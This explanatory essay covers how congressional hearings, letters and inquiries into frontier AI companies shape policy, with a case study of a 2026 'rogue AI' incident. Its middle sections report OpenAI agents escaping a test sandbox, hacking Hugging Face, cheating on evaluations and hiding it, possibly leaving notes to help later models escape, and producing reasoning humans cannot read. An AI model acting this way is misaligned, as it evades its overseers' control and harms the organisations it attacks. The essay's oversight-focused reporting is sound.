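# How Hearings and Government Inquiries into Frontier AI Companies Shape AI Policy

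## What public proceedings are and how they can set an agenda

In hearings and government inquiries, legislators or officials formally question people outside government. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have faced many such proceedings, in the US Congress, in other countries' parliaments and before regulators. Some are held in public and transcribed, while others are held in private or conducted entirely in writing, for example through a letter with a deadline or a legal order to hand over documents. Legislators use them to learn about a technology, press companies over their conduct and build a case for a bill, and often also to show the public that they are doing this work.

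Political scientists have studied for decades whether public proceedings change policy, mostly by looking at older subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and crime. Communication researchers have studied a related question, which is how the press affects which problems people consider important.

### Which companies, and why governments ask them

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify, and most people would add Meta and xAI. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that led the field two years ago no longer does. Legislators who want a fixed threshold have based it on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and California's 2025 law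 on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

The main reason to question the companies rather than independent experts is that the companies have information nobody else has. They know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests, and what their next, unreleased model can do. Ban's *Hearings on the Hill* also points out that legislators are politicians, not experts in the subjects they regulate, so they have to rely on what other people know. This is as true of farm chemicals as it is of AI. Congress has called a growing number of witnesses on AI since 2017.

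The people who know most about a model also have the most money at stake in what the government does about it. American government partly addresses this problem by maintaining competing sources of information, as Jones and Baumgartner (2005) describe in *The Politics of Attention*. Congress has its own offices to estimate budgets and policy effects because it does not trust the executive branch's figures. In their account, political information is plentiful but varies widely in quality and bias, and the hard part is sorting it.

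That seems right for most policy areas but less so for AI. Although opinions about AI are plentiful, first-hand evidence about an unreleased model is scarce, and often only the company can supply it. Legislators also don't choose their sources neutrally. Using data on hearings and witnesses from 1960 to 2018, Ban argues that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape what legislators learn and from whom, which gives party leaders and interest groups a chance to control the flow of information.

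### The instruments

The ways a government can question a company differ in whether it can force anyone to appear or answer, whether the public gets a record, and whether the law punishes a false answer. The table gives the usual position for each, and every entry except the parliamentary inquiry describes the United States.

| Instrument | Power to compel | Public record | Penalty for false statements |
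|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing: a formal session in which a legislative committee questions witnesses | None by itself; most witnesses accept an invitation | Usually, with video and written testimony | Yes: perjury if the witness is under oath, and a general false-statements law can apply without one |
| Closed briefing: a meeting between officials or legislators and outsiders | None | None | Possible in law, hard to prove without a transcript |
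| Letter of inquiry: written questions from legislators | None unless a subpoena follows | Senders often publish the letter; the reply may stay private | Depends on whether the letter belongs to an official committee investigation |
| Subpoena: a legal order to testify or hand over documents | Yes | Not by itself; documents and depositions can stay in committee files | Yes |
| Civil investigative demand: the Federal Trade Commission's compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony | Yes, through a court if necessary | Normally none | Yes |
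| Parliamentary inquiry: a committee's study of a subject, ending in a report | Usually yes on paper; weak against people abroad | Usually, with submissions and transcripts | Yes, as contempt of parliament, though parliaments seldom use it |

A committee can back its invitation to a hearing with the threat of a subpoena, so a chief executive who declines has to guess what the committee will do next. How credible the threat is depends on who is asking. In Congress, committees hold the subpoena power, and many committees' rules give it to the chair, so a member of the minority party can send letters but can't compel anyone to respond. Enforcement is also slow, because the chamber has to vote to hold the person in contempt, and then either the Justice Department has to decide to prosecute or the chamber has to go to court itself.

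The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can send a company a civil investigative demand without a legislator's permission. The company can petition the Commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If it loses and still refuses, the Commission asks a federal judge to order compliance. But these investigations are confidential by default. The agency may obtain a great deal of information that the public doesn't learn about for years, unless the agency brings a case or somebody leaks. A filmed public session is better for changing what other people pay attention to, even if every witness came voluntarily and said little.

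Congress holds both legislative and nonlegislative hearings. A legislative hearing considers a bill, and strict rules decide which committee gets the bill. A nonlegislative hearing has no bill before it, and a committee chair has much more freedom to choose the subject. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) examined every committee hearing on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986, and drew on interviews with committee staff. It found that nonlegislative hearings were particularly important in redefining issues and in helping ambitious chairs encroach on other committees' territory. In the paper's theory, chairs use these hearings to claim future jurisdiction and to force a reluctant rival committee to act.

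A hearing with no bill attached can be a committee's attempt to gain control of the next bill, even if it seems to be for show. Such attempts should be common with AI, since committees on commerce, the judiciary, homeland security and the armed services can all claim part of the subject. The evidence that committees use hearings this way covers only four subjects and ends in 1986, and moving a problem to a different committee does not by itself change the law.

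### Three agendas

In this research, an agenda is a list of problems ranked by how much attention they get. The media agenda is the problems that get the most news coverage. The public agenda is the problems that ordinary people consider most important, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. The policy agenda is the problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Agenda setting is the process by which one group's attention changes what another group treats as important.

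*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), the founding study of how the press sets an agenda, was based on interviews with just 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw chose people who had not definitely decided how to vote and asked them to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks, they collected coverage from the nine newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news, and coded how prominently each issue featured. They counted a television story as major if it ran at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in major news items and the voters' own judgments was +.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

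McCombs and Shaw also tested a rival idea, that voters mainly notice news about their own side. They compared the issues named by the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate with the news as a whole, and then with news about the favoured party alone. The issues matched the news as a whole more closely in 18 of 24 comparisons. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the press affects what people think about more than what they think, quoting the political scientist Bernard Cohen's line that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

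McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that correlations do not prove agenda setting. Their breakdown of the campaign covers only five main issues, from foreign policy to civil rights, and a very high correlation is fairly easy to get with so few. Correlations for single outlets were lower: for major items, they were .94 for the *Durham Morning Herald* and .63 for CBS.

Voters and journalists may also have simply been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw replied that voters had almost no way of observing national politics except through the news. That reply is convincing for voters in Chapel Hill but much less convincing for a senator, who has staff, lobbyists and agency briefings and can call the company directly. Anyone who wants to show that the press influences legislators has to address this problem separately.

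Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting researchers later moved from asking which issues are prominent to asking which attributes of an issue are prominent. This brings agenda setting close to framing, which means presenting a problem so that one cause or remedy seems natural and others do not. If a chatbot harms a teenager, a story about a defective product makes liability law look like the obvious remedy, while a story about machines that their makers cannot control makes licensing look like the obvious one. The two stories could get equal space and still push a committee in different directions, so counting articles will miss part of the coverage's effect.

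### Limited attention and sudden events

The policy agenda is short because officials have limited time. In a review of punctuated equilibrium theory in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) distinguish two ways a government handles problems. Most problems, most of the time, are handled by small communities of specialists. The government as a whole can process thousands of these problems in parallel, and policy on each changes only a little at a time. Occasionally a problem escapes its specialists and reaches the president or Congress as a whole, which can deal with only one or a few such problems at once, and large changes tend to happen then. Punctuated equilibrium is their term for the resulting pattern of long stability with sudden bursts of change.

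Specialists usually lose control of a problem because of a change in its image, the mixture of fact and emotion through which people understand it. A closed circle of specialists controlled civilian nuclear power while Americans connected it with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage, that control began to collapse, and new participants felt entitled to a say. Attention can then attract more attention, so that a modest event produces a large response.

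Jonathan Lewallen, writing on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics (2026), describes attention as a scarce resource, so taking up even a few issues leaves others unaddressed. Researchers call it crowding out when more attention to one risk causes less attention to another. Scarcity makes crowding out possible, but it does not show that any particular risk has been crowded out, since a legislature can also spend more time on a whole subject by spending less on an unrelated one.

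Attention alone does not produce a law. The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is still the usual starting point for explaining what else is needed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his framework as dealing with ambiguity, meaning situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should act on. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally a policy window opens, usually briefly, and someone can join the streams and get the issue onto the agenda.

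Applied to a hearing, this suggests that its effect depends heavily on timing. A dramatic session may establish that a problem exists but produce no policy because there is no workable proposal or not enough votes, while a dull session can matter if a draft bill is waiting. Even after an issue reaches the agenda, officials still have to adopt a policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reserves "adoption" for the point when officials choose one idea over its competitors and formally make it policy.

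Some policy windows open because something goes wrong. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws the public and officials to a problem at the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some changed agendas and policy and others did not. A related article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), found that most focusing events change the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, which often try to expand the issue or contain it. After a spill, for example, an oil company wants to limit discussion to the ship involved, while environmental groups want to discuss oil more broadly. An AI company whose system has caused damage is in a similar position to the oil company, but it may also have the advantage of holding most of the evidence.

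### Two causal claims

People who organise, attend or report on AI hearings tend to assume two things, and it is better to test them separately.

1. Proceedings change policy. Because a committee or regulator questioned a company, some law, rule, budget, enforcement action or company practice differs from what it would otherwise have been.
2. News coverage changes which risks get proceedings. Because the press gave one AI risk more attention than another, officials took that risk up sooner or more often.

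It is hard to establish that press coverage leads to hearings, or that hearings lead to law. The standard illustration is crime policy in the United States. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime and justice all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending in the area doubled between 1969 and 1972, after adjusting for inflation. The three measures then stopped moving together. Crime itself was also rising during the late 1960s, and riots had broken out in major cities. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can identify a primary cause because coverage, public concern and hearings were all reinforcing one another.

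Researchers often measure the policy agenda by counting hearings. On that measure, a burst of hearings on AI puts AI on the agenda by definition, so the count can't show whether the hearings had any effect. Testing whether proceedings change policy requires a later outcome, such as the text of a statute or a change in what a company does. The test also has to allow for the chance that the committee had settled on its bill before it called the first witness.

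The claim that news coverage leads to hearings is hard to test because hearings also generate coverage. Reporters cover the questioning of a chief executive, so a rise in coverage may result from the decision to hold a hearing instead of causing it. Checking which came first can help separate the two. Comparing risks of similar seriousness that got very different amounts of coverage can also help, but such comparisons are hard to set up because people disagree about how serious the various AI risks are.

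The link from news to hearings should be the easier of the two to find, because a chair can schedule a hearing in weeks, while a federal statute needs both chambers and normally the president's signature. Baumgartner and colleagues propose more generally that the public's priorities show up more fully in the decisions that face the least institutional friction. If so, hearings could follow the news closely while the law hardly changes.

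## How a hearing on an AI company is called

A committee chair who wants to question an AI company can do so within weeks. Anyone else in Congress has to persuade a chair first, which can take much longer than the formal steps. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company in July 2026, 76 days passed between the first disclosure and a hearing devoted to the breach.

### From a trigger to a session

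A committee first needs a reason to take up the subject, such as an accident, a news story, a resignation or a bill that needs publicity. It then needs some claim to jurisdiction, which is easy to establish with AI. A House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity held a session on frontier models in June 2026. The House Oversight Committee has a subcommittee for cybersecurity and information technology, and the Senate Commerce Committee also takes up AI. The hearing on the OpenAI breach took place in a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. This looks much like the encroachment on other committees' territory that Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner found in older policy fields.

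The chair sets a date, staff invite witnesses, and the committee posts a notice. The notice for the House Homeland Security Committee's June hearing, *The AI Security Landscape*, lists the title, time, room, options for the public to attend or watch online, and four witnesses. The witnesses came from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Corridor (a security start-up) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights campaign group). Google sent the vice president who runs its threat intelligence group. Companies often send a specialist instead of the chief executive, and a committee that wants technical answers may prefer a specialist.

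If an invited witness declines, the chair can accept a substitute, offer another date, hold the hearing anyway and announce who refused, or seek a subpoena. Some committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, while others require a vote or the agreement of the ranking member, the minority party's most senior member on the committee. Enforcing a subpoena is slow, so a chair who wants a hearing while the public is still interested will usually go ahead without the witness.

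A hearing opens with statements from the chair and the ranking member, and other members can submit theirs in writing. Witnesses often take an oath, as they did at the June session after the chair cited a committee rule, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. They summarise their written testimony, and members then take turns asking questions, usually for about five minutes each, which is long enough for a pointed exchange that news programmes can use but too short to work through a technical incident.

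### Two months of letters

Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered its systems. It suspected an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking abilities internally, and they got out of a test environment that should have had no internet access.

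Members of Congress responded quickly in other ways. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that by 23 July lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models. A bipartisan group of six House members had also proposed compulsory security audits for the developers of the most powerful models. The following week Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, raised the breach at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing and asked a witness from Vanderbilt University about federal testing of AI. The draft bills and some public testimony therefore came about two months before the hearing now associated with the breach.

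The first formal request to OpenAI came from both parties. On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the agents had overcome OpenAI's controls and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in time. Ogles could have called a hearing, as his subcommittee had done on closely related questions eight weeks earlier. A briefing is quicker to arrange, and a company may speak more freely in private.

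Most of the pressure for a public hearing came from House Democrats, who had no power to call one. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that the majority party in each chamber chairs every committee, and Republicans held both majorities in 2026, so they controlled scheduling. House rules entitle the minority on a committee to a day with its own witnesses, but only once a hearing called by the chair is under way.

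The Democrats therefore wrote letters, including three led on 10 August by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In one, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to work with committees to schedule open hearings immediately, with the chief executives of the largest AI companies under oath. The nineteen members who signed it wanted testimony on the causes of the incidents, any negligence by the companies and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also raised the risk that AI would put millions of people out of work. Johnson was not an obvious ally. Stanciuc noted that he had met Altman in June, spoken warmly of the meeting and described a "light touch" approach to regulation.

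The other two letters went to the companies. Twenty-nine members, all Democrats, signed the one to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Twenty-two of them also signed one to Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations in separate incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026).

Members asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions, many with several parts, by 24 August. They asked whether OpenAI had found the breach before Hugging Face did, and when it had fully stopped the agents. They also asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had reported to a government body, to anyone affected or to the public. Other questions covered whether any model had left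 notes to help later models escape OpenAI's control and, finally, what OpenAI still did not know. A member with five minutes at a hearing could not get through one page of these questions, so a letter is better for getting detail, if the company answers.

In *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, Rozen (2026) reported the letters as part of a wider dispute over how strictly to police the industry. Three days before the letters were sent, President Trump had said that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". House Republican chairs who called the AI companies in for questioning would have been going further than their own president had.

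Both companies replied. OpenAI referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and the findings of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. All of this material was public. The blog post and METR's findings came out on 26 August, which suggests that the reply missed the deadline. In a response that his office published on 2 September, Casar called OpenAI's answer "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs, though he could not force it to do so.

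### A chair takes an interest

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the Senate's disaster management subcommittee. On 9 September he opened an investigation with a letter to Altman containing 16 questions and a broad demand for documents, all due on 1 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reported. He sent the letter 55 days after Hugging Face's announcement.

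Hawley gave his reasons in the letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. He was responding to OpenAI's own account of the incident, published two weeks before. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" and called it "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents were out of control. He also mentioned public warnings from AI researchers, including three at Anthropic who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, also linked the timing to that week's news, especially the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both his employer and OpenAI of putting competition ahead of safety.

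Hawley seems to have acted because of a second round of news in late August and early September, when fuller accounts of the breach appeared and people inside the industry began to speak out. The breach alone had not led to a hearing. There is little sign that the House Democrats' letters influenced him. The Democrats had addressed their request to the Speaker, and Hawley was a Republican chair in the Senate. The letters may still have helped keep attention on the subject through August, when Congress is normally in recess.

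Two Democratic senators also made demands that week. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to Altman with seven questions, with answers due on 24 September (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026). He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents on an abandoned German website, and a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had restricted METR and Redwood to data from a single week. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information they could use to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report.

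Blumenthal's letter and Hawley's are both lists of pointed questions with a deadline about two or three weeks away. But Hawley chaired a subcommittee, so he could follow his letter with a hearing, which took place 21 days later.

Hawley said he had invited Altman to testify and Altman had declined. OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute this in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), but said the invitation had arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Five days is short notice for the head of a large company, and Senate committees normally have to announce a hearing a week ahead, so Hawley had probably fixed the date before he sent the invitation. A chair who badly wanted Altman's testimony would have asked earlier or offered another day. But Altman was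 evidently willing to deal with Washington that week, because the day before the hearing, the White House announced a voluntary safety accord that he and other chief executives had signed.

No published account of the hearing mentions an attempt to subpoena him. The senators held their hearing about an OpenAI incident without a witness from the company or its written answers to the chair's questions, which were not due until the next day.

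### "Rogue AI", 30 September 2026

The hearing's full title was "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Five people testified under oath. Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to measure what their models can do. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, partly in protest, and now heads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Paul Ohm is a law professor at Georgetown University. Kurt Gaudette is a senior vice president at Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems.

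Painter gave the fullest account of the breach. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He described the attack on Hugging Face as a side effect of this larger effort.

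This was valuable testimony, but Painter was describing another organisation's systems from limited data. Axios had called the METR and Redwood investigation incomplete and limited in scope. If the *Times* report that Blumenthal cited is right, OpenAI had decided how much the outside investigators could see, and so had shaped much of the evidence senators heard even though it stayed away from the hearing. A witness from OpenAI could have answered questions about the other weeks, though perhaps reluctantly.

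The witnesses' requests to Congress, shown below, come mostly from reports by Liu, LaCasse (*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*), and Krishnan (*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026).

| Witness | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Painter, METR | More public information from companies and the federal government about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour |
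| Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | A legal requirement for "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout development; better monitoring; keeping models' written reasoning readable to humans |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Compulsory disclosure of incident logs, of the computing power spent on safety research, and of data that would help predict when AI can improve itself; possibly a limit on the resources that go into self-improvement |
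| Ohm, Georgetown Law | A right for victims to sue developers and deployers under the main federal anti-hacking law; strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for death or serious injury |
| Gaudette, Dragos | Updated law on sharing information about cyberattacks; a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack |

Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo all wanted outsiders to know more about what happens inside the companies. Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo would compel companies to share this information, and Kokotajlo would also consider slowing some of the work. Hobbhahn's request about readable reasoning was probably the most urgent. Researchers monitor a model partly by reading the text it writes while working through a problem. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that humans could not clearly interpret.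 "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Researchers had already seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before, and he said they had no reliable technical solution.

Ohm focused on legal remedies after damage has occurred. Existing law offers some, such as state negligence and product liability claims and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal hacking law is a poorer fit because prosecutors generally have to prove intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders. Gaudette's evidence was the least related to OpenAI. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had taken a basic precaution. He also said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks.

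Hawley concentrated on liability. He wanted developers to pay when a recklessly designed product causes harm, as other manufacturers do. The day before the hearing, he had announced a bill to that effect, which LaCasse identifies as the AI Agent Accountability Act, co-sponsored by Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies. Because it was announced before the hearing, the testimony can't have been the source of its main idea, although Ohm's suggestions may still affect the wording. Blumenthal used the session to promote an earlier bill he and Hawley had written, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems.

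Senators disagreed most sharply over China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, argued that the United States has to stay competitive, and Ernst said that if America paused, China would not. Their position was closer to the president's than to Hawley's. Democrats were divided. Gary Peters of Michigan described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place", since slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Gallego doubted that China would forgo limits, asking why a government that tightly controls the internet and social media would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

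Gallego's argument works well for deployment, because a government that censors chatrooms has strong reason to restrain agents it can't predict. It is a weaker answer to Ernst, because Beijing could restrict agents in public while its laboratories trained more capable ones as fast as they could. Kokotajlo answered the China objection differently, saying that slowing the leading American companies would also slow China's progress at the frontier. This would hold if Chinese developers depend heavily on following American work. None of the five witnesses was a specialist on China, so the session did little to settle how heavily they do.

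Several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking Democrat, said voluntary commitments would not be enough. Blumenthal dismissed the previous day's White House accord, which Trump had called "morally binding", as unenforceable. According to Krishnan, the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

### A quieter hearing

Most hearings on AI get far less attention than that one did. On 17 September 2025, for example, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2025) held a session called "Shaping Tomorrow: The Future of Artificial Intelligence". The clerk's attendance sheet shows that it lasted 77 minutes and has marks beside the names of four of the six Republicans and two of the four Democrats. The totals at the top of the sheet, 6 and 4, match the subcommittee's full membership, so they could be misread as showing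 that everyone came.

The chair, Nancy Mace, and the ranking member, Shontel Brown, attended. Among the members not marked present were two Democrats, Ro Khanna and Yassamin Ansari, who eleven months later signed the letter asking the Speaker for immediate hearings on AI. This is not unusual, since House members sit on several panels that often meet at the same time, and a member may look in without the clerk recording it. The 2025 session, which had a broad title and no scandal behind it, drew six members. Press reports of "Rogue AI" describe contributions from at least eight senators, in a chamber less than a quarter of the size of the House. The difference suggests how much a specific incident adds to participation.

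A poorly attended hearing can still be useful. The House Oversight Committee printed the record of the 2025 hearing as a numbered government document, and staff who draft a bill years later can find the testimony there. With fewer members waiting, each may also get a second turn to ask questions. But such a hearing can't easily draw the attention of people who were not already following the subject.

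### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Republicans had held the Senate 53–47 and the House by a narrow margin, and they lost at least seven Senate seats, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair every committee and subcommittee. They will set hearing dates, choose most of the witnesses and have the main say over subpoenas.

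This nearly reverses the positions of the people in the Hugging Face case. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, whose expected chair, the California Democrat Robert Garcia, responded to the results by posting "LAWYER UP", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). If the companies again send Casar an answer he considers insufficient, he can ask a chair from his own party for a subpoena. Hawley loses control of his subcommittee and will have to rely on letters or on his Democratic partners, Blumenthal and Murphy. Ernst is retiring from the Senate. The Republican chairs keep their powers until January, and the Senate Banking Committee used its powers in early December to question Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

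More hearings with AI executives in 2027 seem likely, though AI will have to compete for time. Democrats want to investigate subjects such as the independence of the Justice Department and the business interests of the president's family, according to NPR, and the same committees and staff would do much of that work. Jurisdiction could also change, because in early December senators had not decided whether to create a new committee for AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A single committee would give the companies one main chair to deal with. It would also make it harder for someone in Hawley's position to take up AI from a disaster management panel when other chairs have not.

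The elections affect hearings much more than legislation, because Trump can still veto bills and has promised to do so often. AP also found no consensus in Congress on which proposals a final AI bill should include, or on whether federal rules should override state laws.

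## Who testifies and whose account of AI lawmakers repeat

No AI developer sent a witness to the "Rogue AI" hearing in September 2026, but companies are usually well represented when Congress discusses AI. In 2025, more than a third of witnesses on AI came from industry. Critics worry that legislators who hear from companies so often begin to describe AI as the companies do. It is much harder to show that a witness changed a senator's mind than to count witnesses, because senators already have views when they arrive and chairs choose most of the witnesses.

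### Counting witnesses

*Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has the fullest count of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, and 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI famous. The number dropped in 2024 and then rose to 102 in 2025.

The table shows where the witnesses in each two-year Congress came from. The figures for the 119th Congress cover only its first year.

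| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Most witnesses in 2025 did not work for companies. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest witness group, although "other" is one percentage point larger, with roughly 39 of the 102 witnesses compared with 38 from industry. The description is fair if "other" is a leftover category and not a group.

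Stanford HAI also points out that industry's share has nearly tripled, but so few people testified in 2017 and 2018 that the starting figure is unreliable. The percentages for those years are consistent with a total of just 23 witnesses, three of them from industry, in which case two more company witnesses would have raised industry's share from 13% to 20%. The recent rise from 27% to 37% is more reliable. Industry's share barely changed in 2023 and 2024, when committees invited many more witnesses of every kind.

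Stanford HAI links the long rise to the industry's bigger role in AI development. Private companies now release most of the leading models, so they have more technical knowledge to offer and more reason to try to shape policy. Both explanations are plausible, and either would produce the same counts.

Not everyone outside the industry column is a counterweight to it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, had an analyst testify at three House hearings on AI between April and June 2025. In April and May he asked Congress to pause or override state AI laws, which would also have freed AI companies from those laws. That September, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the same idea. The Republicans' witnesses came from R Street, the University of Texas and the Stimson Center, another think tank, and none of them would appear in the industry column. All three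 argued for overriding the states, according to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin.

### What Congress gets from different witnesses

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You 2022) provides a baseline for these shares. It covers 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Across all subjects, about 17% of witnesses came from business, including trade associations and farm groups. Another 25% were federal officials, and 8% came from universities and think tanks.

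The categories don't match Stanford HAI's exactly and the periods barely overlap, but the gaps are too large for definitions alone to explain. In 2025, AI hearings had about twice the normal share of business witnesses, many academics, and relatively few officials. Congress was also hearing from fewer people in general. By the end of the period that Ban and colleagues studied, about a fifth as many witnesses testified as at the peak in the late 1970s.

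The shortage of officials among witnesses may matter more than the large number from companies. Ban and colleagues studied which witnesses supply analytical information, meaning falsifiable claims about a policy rather than anecdotes or personal experience. Using transcripts of House hearings from ten Congresses, starting in 1997, they measured the share of each witness's words associated with reasoning and information-seeking. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, while religious representatives and citizens who spoke only for themselves scored lowest. The difference between officials and citizens was modest, at about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The method also measures only vocabulary, and a witness can use analytical words while being wrong or self-serving. Still, if the pattern holds for AI, Congress is hearing proportionally less from federal officials and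 researchers, two of its better sources of analytical information.

Party politics may explain part of the change. Ban and colleagues found that when different parties hold the House and the presidency, House committees invite fewer federal officials, who work for the president, and more researchers. AI hearings followed this pattern closely until 2025. The share of witnesses from government fell in 2019–20 and 2023–24, when control was divided, and recovered in between. The share from academia rose in those divided years and fell in between.

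In 2025 Republicans controlled both, so government's share should have recovered again, but it fell to 10%. Stanford HAI gives no reason. The earlier match could also be chance, since it involves only a few Congresses, and the swings in AI hearings are several times larger than the two or three percentage points Ban and colleagues found across all subjects.

Committees invite corporations, officials and researchers more often to hearings with no bill attached, when members are still learning. Once there is a bill, they turn to unions, trade associations and membership groups, partly to find out who will support it. Many AI hearings have had no bill attached, so some of industry's large share of witnesses probably reflects how early Congress is in the process. Anyone who distrusts the companies still has reason for concern because, as Ban, Park and You (2025) explain in *How Congress Gathers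 Information*, members are more open to different views before they have a position to defend.

Congress once had its own specialists to consult at that stage. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise committees on science and new technology, and a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. The office's two heaviest users in the House were the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, both of which now hold hearings on AI. After the office closed, they cut the share of their witnesses from universities and think tanks by about a quarter or more, relative to other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that because Republicans cut committee staff at the same time, too few people remained to find and prepare such witnesses.

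Chairs also have political reasons to prefer some witnesses. Ban and colleagues conclude that legislators pick witnesses who fit their goals. If so, we should expect a witness and a chair to agree even if neither has persuaded the other.

### Altman's testimony in May 2023

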